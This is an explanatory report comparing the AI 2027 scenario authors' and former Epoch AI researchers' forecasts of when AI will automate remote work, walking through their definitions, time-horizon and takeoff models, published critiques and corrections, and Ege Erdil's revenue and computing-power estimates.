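# When will AI automate remote work? The disagreement between the AI 2027 authors and researchers from Epoch AI

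## Who disagrees about automating remote work, and what exactly do they disagree about?

AI forecasters use "remote work" to mean work that a person could do from a computer at home. This includes programming, bookkeeping, translation, contract drafting and much of management, but not nursing or plumbing, which require someone to be physically present. Forecasters treat remote work as a separate category because an AI system could do it without a robot. Many people who study AI expect it to take over every remote job eventually, but their predicted dates differ by more than a decade.

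Two groups have publicly disagreed since 2023 about when AI will automate remote work. One wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows AI progress month by month. The other worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that measures how capable AI models are, and then founded a company, Mechanize, to speed up that automation.

### The people and their organisations

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* in April 2025. This report calls them and their later colleagues "the scenario authors". Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario. Until April 2024 he worked at OpenAI on policies for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches people across all mental work. He described the job in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the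 podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing a clause that forbade him to disparage OpenAI, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts in an interview about the scenario, also titled *AI 2027*. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The scenario authors have since published a second work, *AI 2040*, and update their forecasts every few months.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett (the Epoch alumni) are on the other side. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022, and Erdil and Barnett did research there. The three launched Mechanize in the same month that *AI 2027* came out. Fortune reported that the launch led to online ridicule of Besiroglu and questions about Epoch's integrity.

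Mechanize creates tasks and grading for reinforcement learning, a way of training an AI model by trial and error. AI companies do the training itself. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* describes a mock office desktop where a model might work, with an email inbox, coding tools, chat channels and a browser. Mechanize started with software engineering, and its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy.

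In August 2026 Google was in talks to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. The hiring had gone through by September. Besiroglu moved to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly went too, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting. Guive Assadi became chief executive of what remained, and the company expected to carry on without its founding team. The September report gives no date for Erdil's move, but he had joined by 27 November, when Patel (2026) introduced him as a DeepMind researcher in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

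Patel, who hosted half of the main exchanges between the two groups, has ties to both. In 2025 he disclosed that he was an angel investor in Mechanize. In November 2026 he thanked Larsen for working with him on parts of his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He also wrote in the essay that he now expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was most of a decade away or more.

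Erdil's forecasts never represented Epoch as a whole. When he and Barnett compared their views on Epoch's podcast in March 2025, the institute introduced the episode by saying that timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some stated ability) differed substantially within its research team. Barnett thought his own timelines were close to the shortest on the staff and Erdil's the longest, and he named two other colleagues whose views were close to his. The two men put the gap between them at roughly a factor of three. They estimated that another gap of about the same size separated Barnett from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who was then talking about Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027. The phrase "the Epoch view" was therefore a poor description of a divided staff in 2025, and it is less accurate now that Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett have all left.

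### The exchanges

Six public exchanges carry most of the argument.

- In November 2023 Erdil, Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster of AI progress, published a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong, with Kokotajlo's dates about ten times nearer than Erdil's and Cotra's in between.
- Epoch's podcast of March 2025 set Erdil against Barnett, a disagreement inside one institute.
- Alexander and Kokotajlo took Patel through *AI 2027* in April 2025, on the day they released it.
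- Later that month Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel why they put the automation of all remote work some two decades off and thought the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, mistaken.
- Erdil then wrote an essay, also in April 2025, making the case for timelines of several decades.
- On 27 November 2026 Kokotajlo and Erdil talked to each other on Patel's podcast, and Patel, who had expected a debate, found that they agreed on far more than he had thought.

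Kokotajlo and Erdil answered each other directly only in 2023 and 2026. In between, each side explained its views to an interviewer, a colleague or its own readers. The questions changed from one occasion to the next, which makes it easy to compare two numbers that aren't comparable.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Several different events have gone by the name of full automation, or have stood in for it.

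| Target | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of remote jobs automatable (2023 dialogue) | AI could do nearly all the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023 | The hardest 1%, and whether employers use the AI |
| "Literally everything" (Erdil, April 2025) | AI could do every task that a person could do remotely | Physical work, and whether employers use the AI |
| Full automation of the economy (Mechanize, April 2025) | AI does all valuable work, physical work included | The order in which jobs go |
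| Economic growth above 5% (Erdil and Barnett, March 2025) | US or world output grows by more than 5% a year for a couple of years running | Which jobs AI does, and how many people still work |

Automating all remote work can take years longer than automating 99% of it, because the last 1% will presumably be the jobs that are hardest to automate. When Patel asked for a date, Besiroglu said the answer depended on whether the AI had to do everything that people can do remotely or only most of it, and Erdil chose everything. Mechanize set itself a slightly easier test, AI that can take on "nearly every responsibility a human could carry out at a computer".

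The meaning of "remote" also varies. The 2023 question was about jobs that were already fully remote, but in March 2025 Erdil recalled it as being about any job that could in principle be done remotely. His version is more demanding because it includes the many office jobs that employers keep on site out of habit or policy.

A job is automatable once AI could do it, but it is automated only once AI does it in the real economy. Automation can lag because employers need time to learn what the AI can do, trust it and rearrange work around it, and because the AI has to cost less than the person. After the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo explained that he expected AI to become able to do nearly all remote tasks, and then nearly all physical ones, within a year, possibly within a month, but that replacing workers would probably take longer. The absence of mass unemployment therefore doesn't by itself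 refute a forecast about automatability, though the forecasters still need to provide other evidence that AI can do the work.

Growth is a different target because it measures AI's effect on the economy rather than a particular ability. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, so a sustained 5% would be a marked change. It could come before full automation, if AI took over enough tasks in enough industries, or well after it, if adoption was slow. Barnett's median for AI capable of driving growth of 30% a year was 10 to 15 years away, perhaps less. (A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened.) His median for the growth itself was 20 years away or slightly more, because he was only 70 to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce such growth.

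Barnett's date for growth is later than his date for capable AI because the AI might arrive without bringing that growth. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI arrives within 12 years, and a 75% chance that it brings 30% growth if it does. The chance of such growth within 12 years is then at most 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%, assuming nothing else could cause it. For the chance of growth to reach 50%, the chance of the AI has to reach two thirds, which happens only some years later. Quoting Barnett's date for growth as his date for capable AI would therefore make him look much more cautious than he was.

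The AI 2027 team forecasts a separate set of milestones. The lowest is the Automated Coder (AC), AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Both milestones concern work inside an AI company, so a system could meet either definition and still be bad at accounting or negotiation.

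Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the closest match to full automation of remote work. It is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, and Lifland and colleagues also describe it as able to automate all white-collar work. But most remote jobs require only ordinary competence, so AI might be able to do them before it could beat the leading expert in every field. "Virtually all" also allows a few exceptions that Erdil's "literally everything" does not. TED-AI is defined by ability, so the forecast could be right even if offices still employed people when it arrived.

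Lifland and colleagues think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Patel reports Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040, but his written introduction doesn't specify whether that includes physical work. If it does, the gap between Erdil and the scenario authors on remote work alone is smaller than the gap between their dates. Erdil's median also doesn't show how uncertain he is, since he still sees a 10 to 20% chance of a runaway in AI research within three years.

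### Common ground and points of dispute

Erdil and Kokotajlo both expect AI to transform the economy. In April 2025 Erdil rejected a style of forecasting, which he associated with the economist Robin Hanson, that extrapolates from the tiny share of the economy AI has automated so far and concludes that full automation is centuries away. He and Besiroglu expected AI to bring explosive economic growth, and Erdil mentioned a tenfold acceleration as an example. Kokotajlo expects changes at least as large. The 2023 dialogue included forecasts for a thousandfold rise in humanity's energy use. Some readers found the prospect absurd, but Kokotajlo expected it a few years after the automation of remote work.

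Both groups also reason from compute, the computing power that AI runs on. Developers use training compute to build a model, by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal settings. The finished model uses inference compute whenever it works, so inference compute determines how many copies can work at once and what each costs. Besiroglu measures past progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of training compute, and *AI 2027* came with a forecast by Dean of how much compute the leading companies would have. If the inference compute needed for a job costs more than the worker's salary, the employer has reason to keep the worker even though AI could do the job.

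By November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo also agreed on some political questions. According to Patel's summary, both thought that the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 was large enough that society needs a workable plan for it, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may one day want a treaty on superintelligence.

The first remaining dispute is over how quickly AI will gain the abilities it lacks. Erdil and Besiroglu argued in 2025 that remote jobs require several skills AI did not yet have, including the ability to pursue a goal over a long period and recover when the plan fails, and that each might take years of work and far more compute to develop. Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly once AI is doing the research to fix them.

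Kokotajlo's forecast depends on AI research being automated first. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies plan to automate their own research before other work so that they can move faster. The Epoch alumni expect the transformation to come from AI doing ordinary jobs across the economy. Mechanize launched with a bet that most of the value would come from those jobs and not from "geniuses in a data center". Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, which would leave out the accompanying changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

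Erdil says the main disagreement is about a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the stock of chips and human-produced data stays fixed, but automated researchers find ways to get more out of the chips. This yields better automated researchers, which find further improvements, and the loop continues through many factors of ten before it stops. Ten years of progress might then happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in this scenario, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not within the next few years. They disagree about how much each round of research improves the software and whether the automated researchers would run short of chips for their experiments. They also weigh current evidence differently. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier because of signs that AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic. Despite these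 signs, Erdil still puts the odds for the next three years at one in five or lower.

The two sides also disagree about what to do. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially, and then an international agreement, because they believe companies are not on course to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. This stems from a disagreement about how AI systems would treat people they outnumber and outthink, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice.

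## How does AI 2027 get from automated coding to automated remote work within about a year?

*AI 2027* first estimates when AI will take over the coding at a leading AI company, then how quickly AI will improve once it is helping to build its own successors. As Alexander summarised the result in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The forecast pays little attention to other remote jobs, such as bookkeeping and translation. In this account, AI becomes able to do them late, largely as a result of the earlier progress inside the AI company.

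### Forecasting the superhuman coder

The first part of the forecast is about a milestone called the superhuman coder. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland described it as an AI that a company would value as highly as 30 copies of each of its human coders, all sped up 30 times. Later forecasts replaced it with the Automated Coder, which only has to match the company's actual coders and so should arrive sooner.

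*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive by extending a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecast starts from a figure published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate on METR's software tasks. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

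Jurkovic's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of working time, or about 250 hours. That is about a thousand times the starting horizon of 15 minutes, so the horizon has to double ten times. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, this takes 45 months, from March 2025 to December 2028.

But the two forecasters also considered a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6. Ten doublings then take about 29 months, and any number of doublings takes less than 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The accelerating curve therefore goes to infinity by month 45, when the steady curve reaches 250 hours.

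The difficulty of the target therefore matters much less on the accelerating curve. Lifland thought a superhuman coder might need a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task, about 80 times Jurkovic's figure. Reaching Lifland's figure instead of Jurkovic's takes more than two years longer on the steady curve, but less than eight months longer on the accelerating one.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons to expect doublings to get easier. Progress in METR's data had recently sped up, and they had the intuition that going from one-month to two-month projects takes few new skills, fewer than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland gave the accelerating curve a 45% chance, the steady one 45%, and a slowing one 10%.

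The full model also adds about four months for making the AI 30 times faster and cheaper than people, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than those available to the public. It also accounts for AI speeding up the research along the way. In a typical run, research goes about 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI at the start, and about 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives.

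Lifland and Jurkovic built a second model. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems, and adds time to close seven gaps that cover everything the benchmark leaves out. Lifland allowed 3 months for learning to handle large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests and clear instructions, and nearly 7 for reducing cost and increasing speed. His medians for all seven gaps add up to about three and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace, which the research speed-up then shortens.

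The first model gave a median of 2027 with either forecaster's settings, and the second gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. When the forecasters also considered factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while the median from three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch was 2033. The scenario's date, March 2027, was earlier than all of these overall medians. Lifland told AXRP that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years, which is compatible with a later median because the forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

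### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of these models and their code. It mainly criticized the accelerating curve, whose doublings always add up to 45 months. One could lower the starting horizon from 15 minutes to a nanosecond and the curve would still reach infinity on the same day. The physicist also argued that one could not distinguish this curve from others using METR's eleven data points. Two different accelerating curves fitted them about equally well, but one goes to infinity by 2030 and the other reaches a horizon of a few months.

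There were also plainer mistakes. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that help from AI had made AI progress about two thirds faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup was 3 to 30%. The RE-Bench model came with a fitted curve for progress on the benchmark, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Kokotajlo and Alexander also compared new AI models with the forecast using a graph that neither forecasting model had produced.

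The scenario authors paid titotal $500 for finding errors and published a detailed reply late in 2025. They conceded a good deal:

- The code overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland and Jurkovic had intended a speed-up of 1.87 at the halfway point of a typical run, and the code produced 3.06. Fixing this moved the median date back by about nine months.
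- The graph was not a run of the model, and the authors found a further bug in it themselves.
- They withdrew one argument for acceleration, which was that companies now release models sooner after building them. As titotal pointed out, this would make the underlying progress slower than it looks.
- They agreed that the RE-Bench part served little purpose, and left it out of their next model.

After the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon model with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

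They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument is that AI will eventually do better than people at coding tasks of every length. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon, because it would not start to fail at any task length. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite, so the doublings must get faster at some point. They replied to the nanosecond example that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which moves the whole curve later.

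That is a fair answer to the example, and the argument about infinite horizons is a reason to expect acceleration eventually. But it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the date depends heavily on both. Lifland told AXRP that he originally picked the 10% figure because it seemed roughly reasonable. For the next model, he relied mainly on his own sense of how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, with some weight on fitting past data. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one parameter in the newer model can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The corrected model still makes an early date plausible, but much of the support for it comes from the forecasters' judgement about the shape of the curve.

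### From coder to superintelligence

For the second part of the forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It also assumes that the company gets no more training compute after that, so all further progress has to come from better software.

They then set out three more milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher, in this early version, does the job of the best human researcher but 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and median researchers at the company. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every kind of mental work.

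For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without using AI. They then divided that time by the speed-up that AI would provide.

| Gap | Research time for humans alone | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
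| Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Take the first gap. If research went five times as fast throughout, four years of work would take 0.8 years, or nearly ten months. If it went 25 times as fast throughout, it would take about two months. The speed-up grows as the AI improves, and Kokotajlo and Lifland let it grow exponentially, so that it is about 11 when half the work remains. Adding up the time for each small slice of the work gives

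(4 ÷ 5) × (1 − 1/5) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.40 years,

where 4 ÷ 5 is the time at the starting speed, and the other two fives are the factor by which the speed-up grows across the gap. That is just under five months. The simulated figure is a little lower because the first superhuman coder may already be good enough at research. The same sum for the other two gaps gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, as in the table.

The three gaps together would take 118 years of human research to close. A constant fivefold speed-up would reduce that to almost 24 years. In the forecast it takes about one year, because each milestone speeds up research towards the next.

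Kokotajlo and Lifland got the four years by imagining what the coder might still lack. They guessed that people could supply the missing skills in about two years if the coder only needs new training tasks, and in about five years if the new training also takes much more compute or if the gap requires a real scientific advance.

AI 2027 estimates the coder's fivefold speed-up by considering a research team's working month. The team might write code 100 times faster, but it would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. AI 2027 then estimates how much the team could gain by giving all its chips to the most promising project for a while, running smaller experiments, and catching bugs before they waste compute. Multiplying these gains gives 5.8, which it rounds down to five.

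Kokotajlo and Lifland extended this item-by-item method to the Superhuman AI Researcher and got a speed-up of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They used surveys instead. Six safety researchers had answered a poll about how much they would slow down with a tenth of their compute. Eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had estimated how much faster their company would go if everyone were as good as its best people. Five people with experience at leading AI companies had guessed, for an earlier report, the effect of having 30 fast copies of every colleague. Two ways of combining such answers gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25.

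The agreement between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same adjustment for making everyone as good as the best researcher. AI 2027 also acknowledges that its figure of five for the coder comes from the method it distrusts at the next step.

The 19 years for the second gap follow from the estimate for the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that ten years' worth of research would produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more would produce one as good as its best. The step from median to best thus increases the total by half. The second gap is twice as large as that step, so the total must grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60 years for the second gap. Small changes in the guesses about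 the first gap therefore change the estimate for the second a lot, so its 80% range runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

Some critics said that the model assumes an intelligence explosion driven by software. Lifland denied this, pointing out that a substantial share of the simulated runs contain no such explosion and that at least a tenth of all runs had not reached superintelligence by 2100. A sceptic could also enter longer gaps and get an explosion in fewer than half the runs.

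He is right that the explosion results from the numbers and isn't built into the method. But the simulation varied only the lengths of the gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they had no time to model uncertainty about the speed-ups, so every run used 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. The range of outcomes therefore doesn't account for doubt that automated researchers could make progress 250 times faster on a fixed number of chips. The latest outcomes, on the other hand, may be too late, because they depend on the company getting no new training compute for decades.

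### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both parts with a single simulation. It centers on effective compute, which is the training compute behind the leading AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If better methods let a company get the same result from half the chips, its effective compute has doubled. The model extrapolates the time-horizon trend over effective compute rather than calendar time, so a chip shortage or a hiring slowdown delays the Automated Coder, and help from AI brings it closer.

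The model also splits the skills of AI research into coding, which covers everything involved in carrying out an experiment, and research taste, which covers choosing which experiments to run, interpreting the results and setting the overall direction. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because the company has limited compute for experiments. Lifland recalled on AXRP that in the model even unlimited coding labour makes software research only about 15 times faster. Better taste can keep helping for longer because it gets more out of each experiment. The first stage of the simulation ends with the Automated Coder, and the second ends with an AI whose taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers.

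The third stage can speed up or fizzle out. Better taste produces more useful research from the same experiments. That research makes software more efficient, which allows an AI with better taste. But each gain in efficiency takes more research than the last. Lifland compares two numbers. The first is how many factors of ten accumulated research must grow by to make software ten times more efficient. The second is how many factors of ten the company's research effort then grows by because taste has improved. If the second number is larger, progress speeds up without any new chips. The real values are the subject of a separate dispute about the returns to research.

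With Lifland's median settings and an accelerating horizon, the old time-horizon model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project traced about two of the five years to a smaller effect from AI-assisted research. Part of this came from fixing the bug that titotal had found, and part from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would go on improving twice as fast indefinitely, even as the easy improvements ran out. Slower growth in compute and staff added about another year, and so did the need for compute to run experiments, which the old model had ignored. The remaining year came from updated estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend.

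The step to superintelligence also became slower. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model's median case, it takes 1.2 times as long if only taste is improving, so progress on taste alone slows down. The doublings get faster in 38% of runs. With Lifland's settings, superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of runs. He raised this to 30% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. His median for the step was two years, and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Getting from automated coding to superintelligence in a year, as in *AI 2027*, was still a serious possibility but no longer the central expectation.

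A sharp speedup in research remained more likely if the superhuman coder came early. Among runs with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had research speeding up even more sharply than in the old model, compared with about 17% of all runs. Lifland argues that an early coder would be a sign that AI needs relatively little compute and few new ideas to gain abilities, so the later steps probably wouldn't need much of either.

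Some newspapers reported the new dates so inaccurately that the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The forecasts changed again in 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a method that uses how much AI speeds up human coders to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. This makes the forecasts less dependent on time horizons.

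### Why other remote work comes later

The milestone closest to automated remote work is Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulation defines this as an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

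The scenario authors think AI will normally reach this point only after it has automated AI research. Erdil and Barnett had objected that research requires so many abilities that AI might automate it after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it requires many abilities, but they expect it to be automated earlier because AI companies want to automate their own research first and have plenty of data on how their staff do it, and because the work is almost entirely mental. They add that coding has already been one of the jobs most exposed to AI.

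They also expect skill at AI research to carry over to other work. They think an AI far better than people at AI research would need only a moderate further improvement to be far better at everything else, especially if its training included tasks meant to teach general skills. They estimate that this improvement is about half as large as the one from the Superhuman AI Researcher to the superintelligent one. One of the forecasters, replying to the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, called research taste the key skill and "relatively domain-general", while acknowledging that expertise in a field helps.

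This is an intuition, and any forecast about remote work depends heavily on it. A company can check new training methods by running experiments on its own computers, but it can't test that way whether an AI would handle a difficult client well. The December 2025 model uses a formula to convert research ability into general ability, instead of simulating other occupations one by one. The AI Futures Project describes the formula as very rough.

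The account doesn't depend on transfer alone, because an AI that can't yet replace an office worker might still help to build one that can. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that two weaknesses of current AI might prove serious: it doesn't keep learning on the job as an employee does, and it needs far more examples than a person to learn something new. But he doubted that AI had to overcome either weakness before it could greatly speed up AI research. A company could work around them by retraining its models often, pooling what thousands of copies had learned and giving them large stores of notes. He expected automated researchers to find better solutions soon after research sped up.

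## How did Ege Erdil arrive at two decades?

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until full automation of remote work, and a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. *AI 2027* starts from what AI can do inside an AI company, while Erdil started from the wider economy and considered AI's revenue and the computing power available to it. He supported his estimate with two rough calculations. One projects the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA forward until it matches the pay of everyone who could do their job from home. The other compares the world's AI chips with the world's human brains.

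### Extending NVIDIA's revenue

Erdil objected that people who expect full automation soon often cite AI's enormous improvement over five years, and how little it seems to have left to learn, without saying which trend they are extending. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and nobody knows how impressive a model has to be before it can do a whole job. Labour's share of the US economy is easier to measure, but extending its trend would put automation a century or more away. He preferred to extend the trend in NVIDIA's revenue, because the company reports it every quarter and sells to large technology firms as well as to AI developers.

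He then estimated the revenue that full automation would correspond to. About 60% of US output goes to workers, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because these jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

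Customers spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024. To reach $20 trillion, that figure has to grow 200-fold, or double 7.6 times. At one doubling a year, this takes 7.6 years, which matches the 7 to 8 years Erdil got by extending the exponential trend.

He did not expect the doublings to keep up that pace. Since early 2023, NVIDIA's revenue had grown roughly in a straight line, with annualised revenue (one quarter's revenue multiplied by four) rising by about $20 billion every quarter. If that continued, the growth rate would halve each time revenue doubled, and revenue would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought this far too pessimistic and chose a curve between straight-line growth and steady doubling, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.4 years, the third takes 2.0 and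 the seventh takes 8.5.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Length of the seventh doubling | Time from $100 billion to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 7.6 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 11 years |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 18 years |
| 30% | 8.5 years | 34 years |
| 50% (close to a straight line) | 64 years | about 210 years |

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% did not matter for his conclusion, because any slowdown would put full automation decades away. That claim is too strong, because if the growth rate falls by only 10% with each doubling, revenue reaches $20 trillion in 11 years.

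The 30% curve also gives a later date than Erdil's median, at least if revenue starts at $100 billion and initially doubles in a year. Revenue then reaches $3.2 trillion, about a sixth of the target, in less than 12 years, and takes another 22 to reach the target. But Erdil expects economic growth to speed up once AI has automated much of the economy, because people would reinvest the extra output in chips, factories and research. If this effect began at a sixth of the target, the last doublings would be faster than the curve implies. That may be why he said 20 years and not 34, though he did not say so.

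The estimate also depends heavily on the target. Setting it at $20 trillion assumes that customers would pay as much for the chips as they now pay the workers. If AI did all the same work for a tenth of the wages, the target would fall to $2 trillion, and the 30% curve would reach it in about nine years. Customers would probably buy more work if it were cheaper, so revenue might not fall that far below today's wages, but there is no strong reason for the two to be equal.

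Erdil expected a slowdown because fast-growing industries usually slow down, and his example was the internet. By his figures, the worldwide revenue of internet companies rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, or about ten doublings. By 2025 it was still below $10 trillion, which he counted as at most two more doublings after inflation. After 2000, revenue took more than twelve years to double, compared with about one year in the 1990s. Extending the 1990s trend would have put internet revenue above $20 trillion before 2005.

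That slowdown looks sharper or milder depending on which companies are counted. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026) cites a list of 199 internet stocks with combined sales of $21 billion in October 1999. Erdil's $800 billion must include much revenue from other businesses. Starting from the narrower group would show much more growth after 2000, and therefore a milder slowdown.

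### Comparing chips with brains

Erdil also doubted that AI would do office work much more cheaply than people, at least at first. He relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks the human brain evolved to do well tend to be the hardest for machines. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that an AI agent carries out on its own. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on harder jobs. He concluded that automating all remote work would initially take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it.

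The calculation counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums and multiplications that a chip performs. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. Erdil supposed that the world would then spend $10 trillion a year on computing power for AI, which he called generous:

3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × 10¹³ dollars a year = 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year.

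A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 10²⁶ FLOP per second. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, eight billion brains do about 10²⁵. AI would therefore have around ten times the computing power of all humanity, and Erdil thought this was a reasonable point for AI's work to become more economically important than human work.

At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Reaching 10²⁶ would take a 25,000-fold increase. Raising annual spending from $100 billion to $10 trillion would provide a factor of 100. The remaining factor of 250 has to come from cheaper computing, which means about eight doublings in 20 years, or one every two and a half years.

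On a steady path, each factor of ten takes about four and a half years, so an error in any one number changes the date fairly little. If a brain does ten times as much computing as Erdil assumed, automation comes four or five years later. But two of his choices both make the date later. The first is the extra factor of ten, which adds about five years to the 15 or so that the steady path takes to match all human brains. The second is that he compared AI with everyone alive, though his argument only requires it to match the people who do remote jobs. If they are a tenth of humanity, the steady path matches them in about ten and a half years. On the other hand, companies use many of their chips to train new models, which leaves fewer to do remote work and would delay automation.

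Forecasters have compared computers with brains for decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's introduction to its December 2025 model, recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 version estimated the computing power needed to train an AI system comparable to a brain, and gave a median of 2050. Epoch's GATE model, which also includes the effect of AI on AI research, gives 2034 with its median settings. The AI Futures Project considers this method's record surprisingly good.

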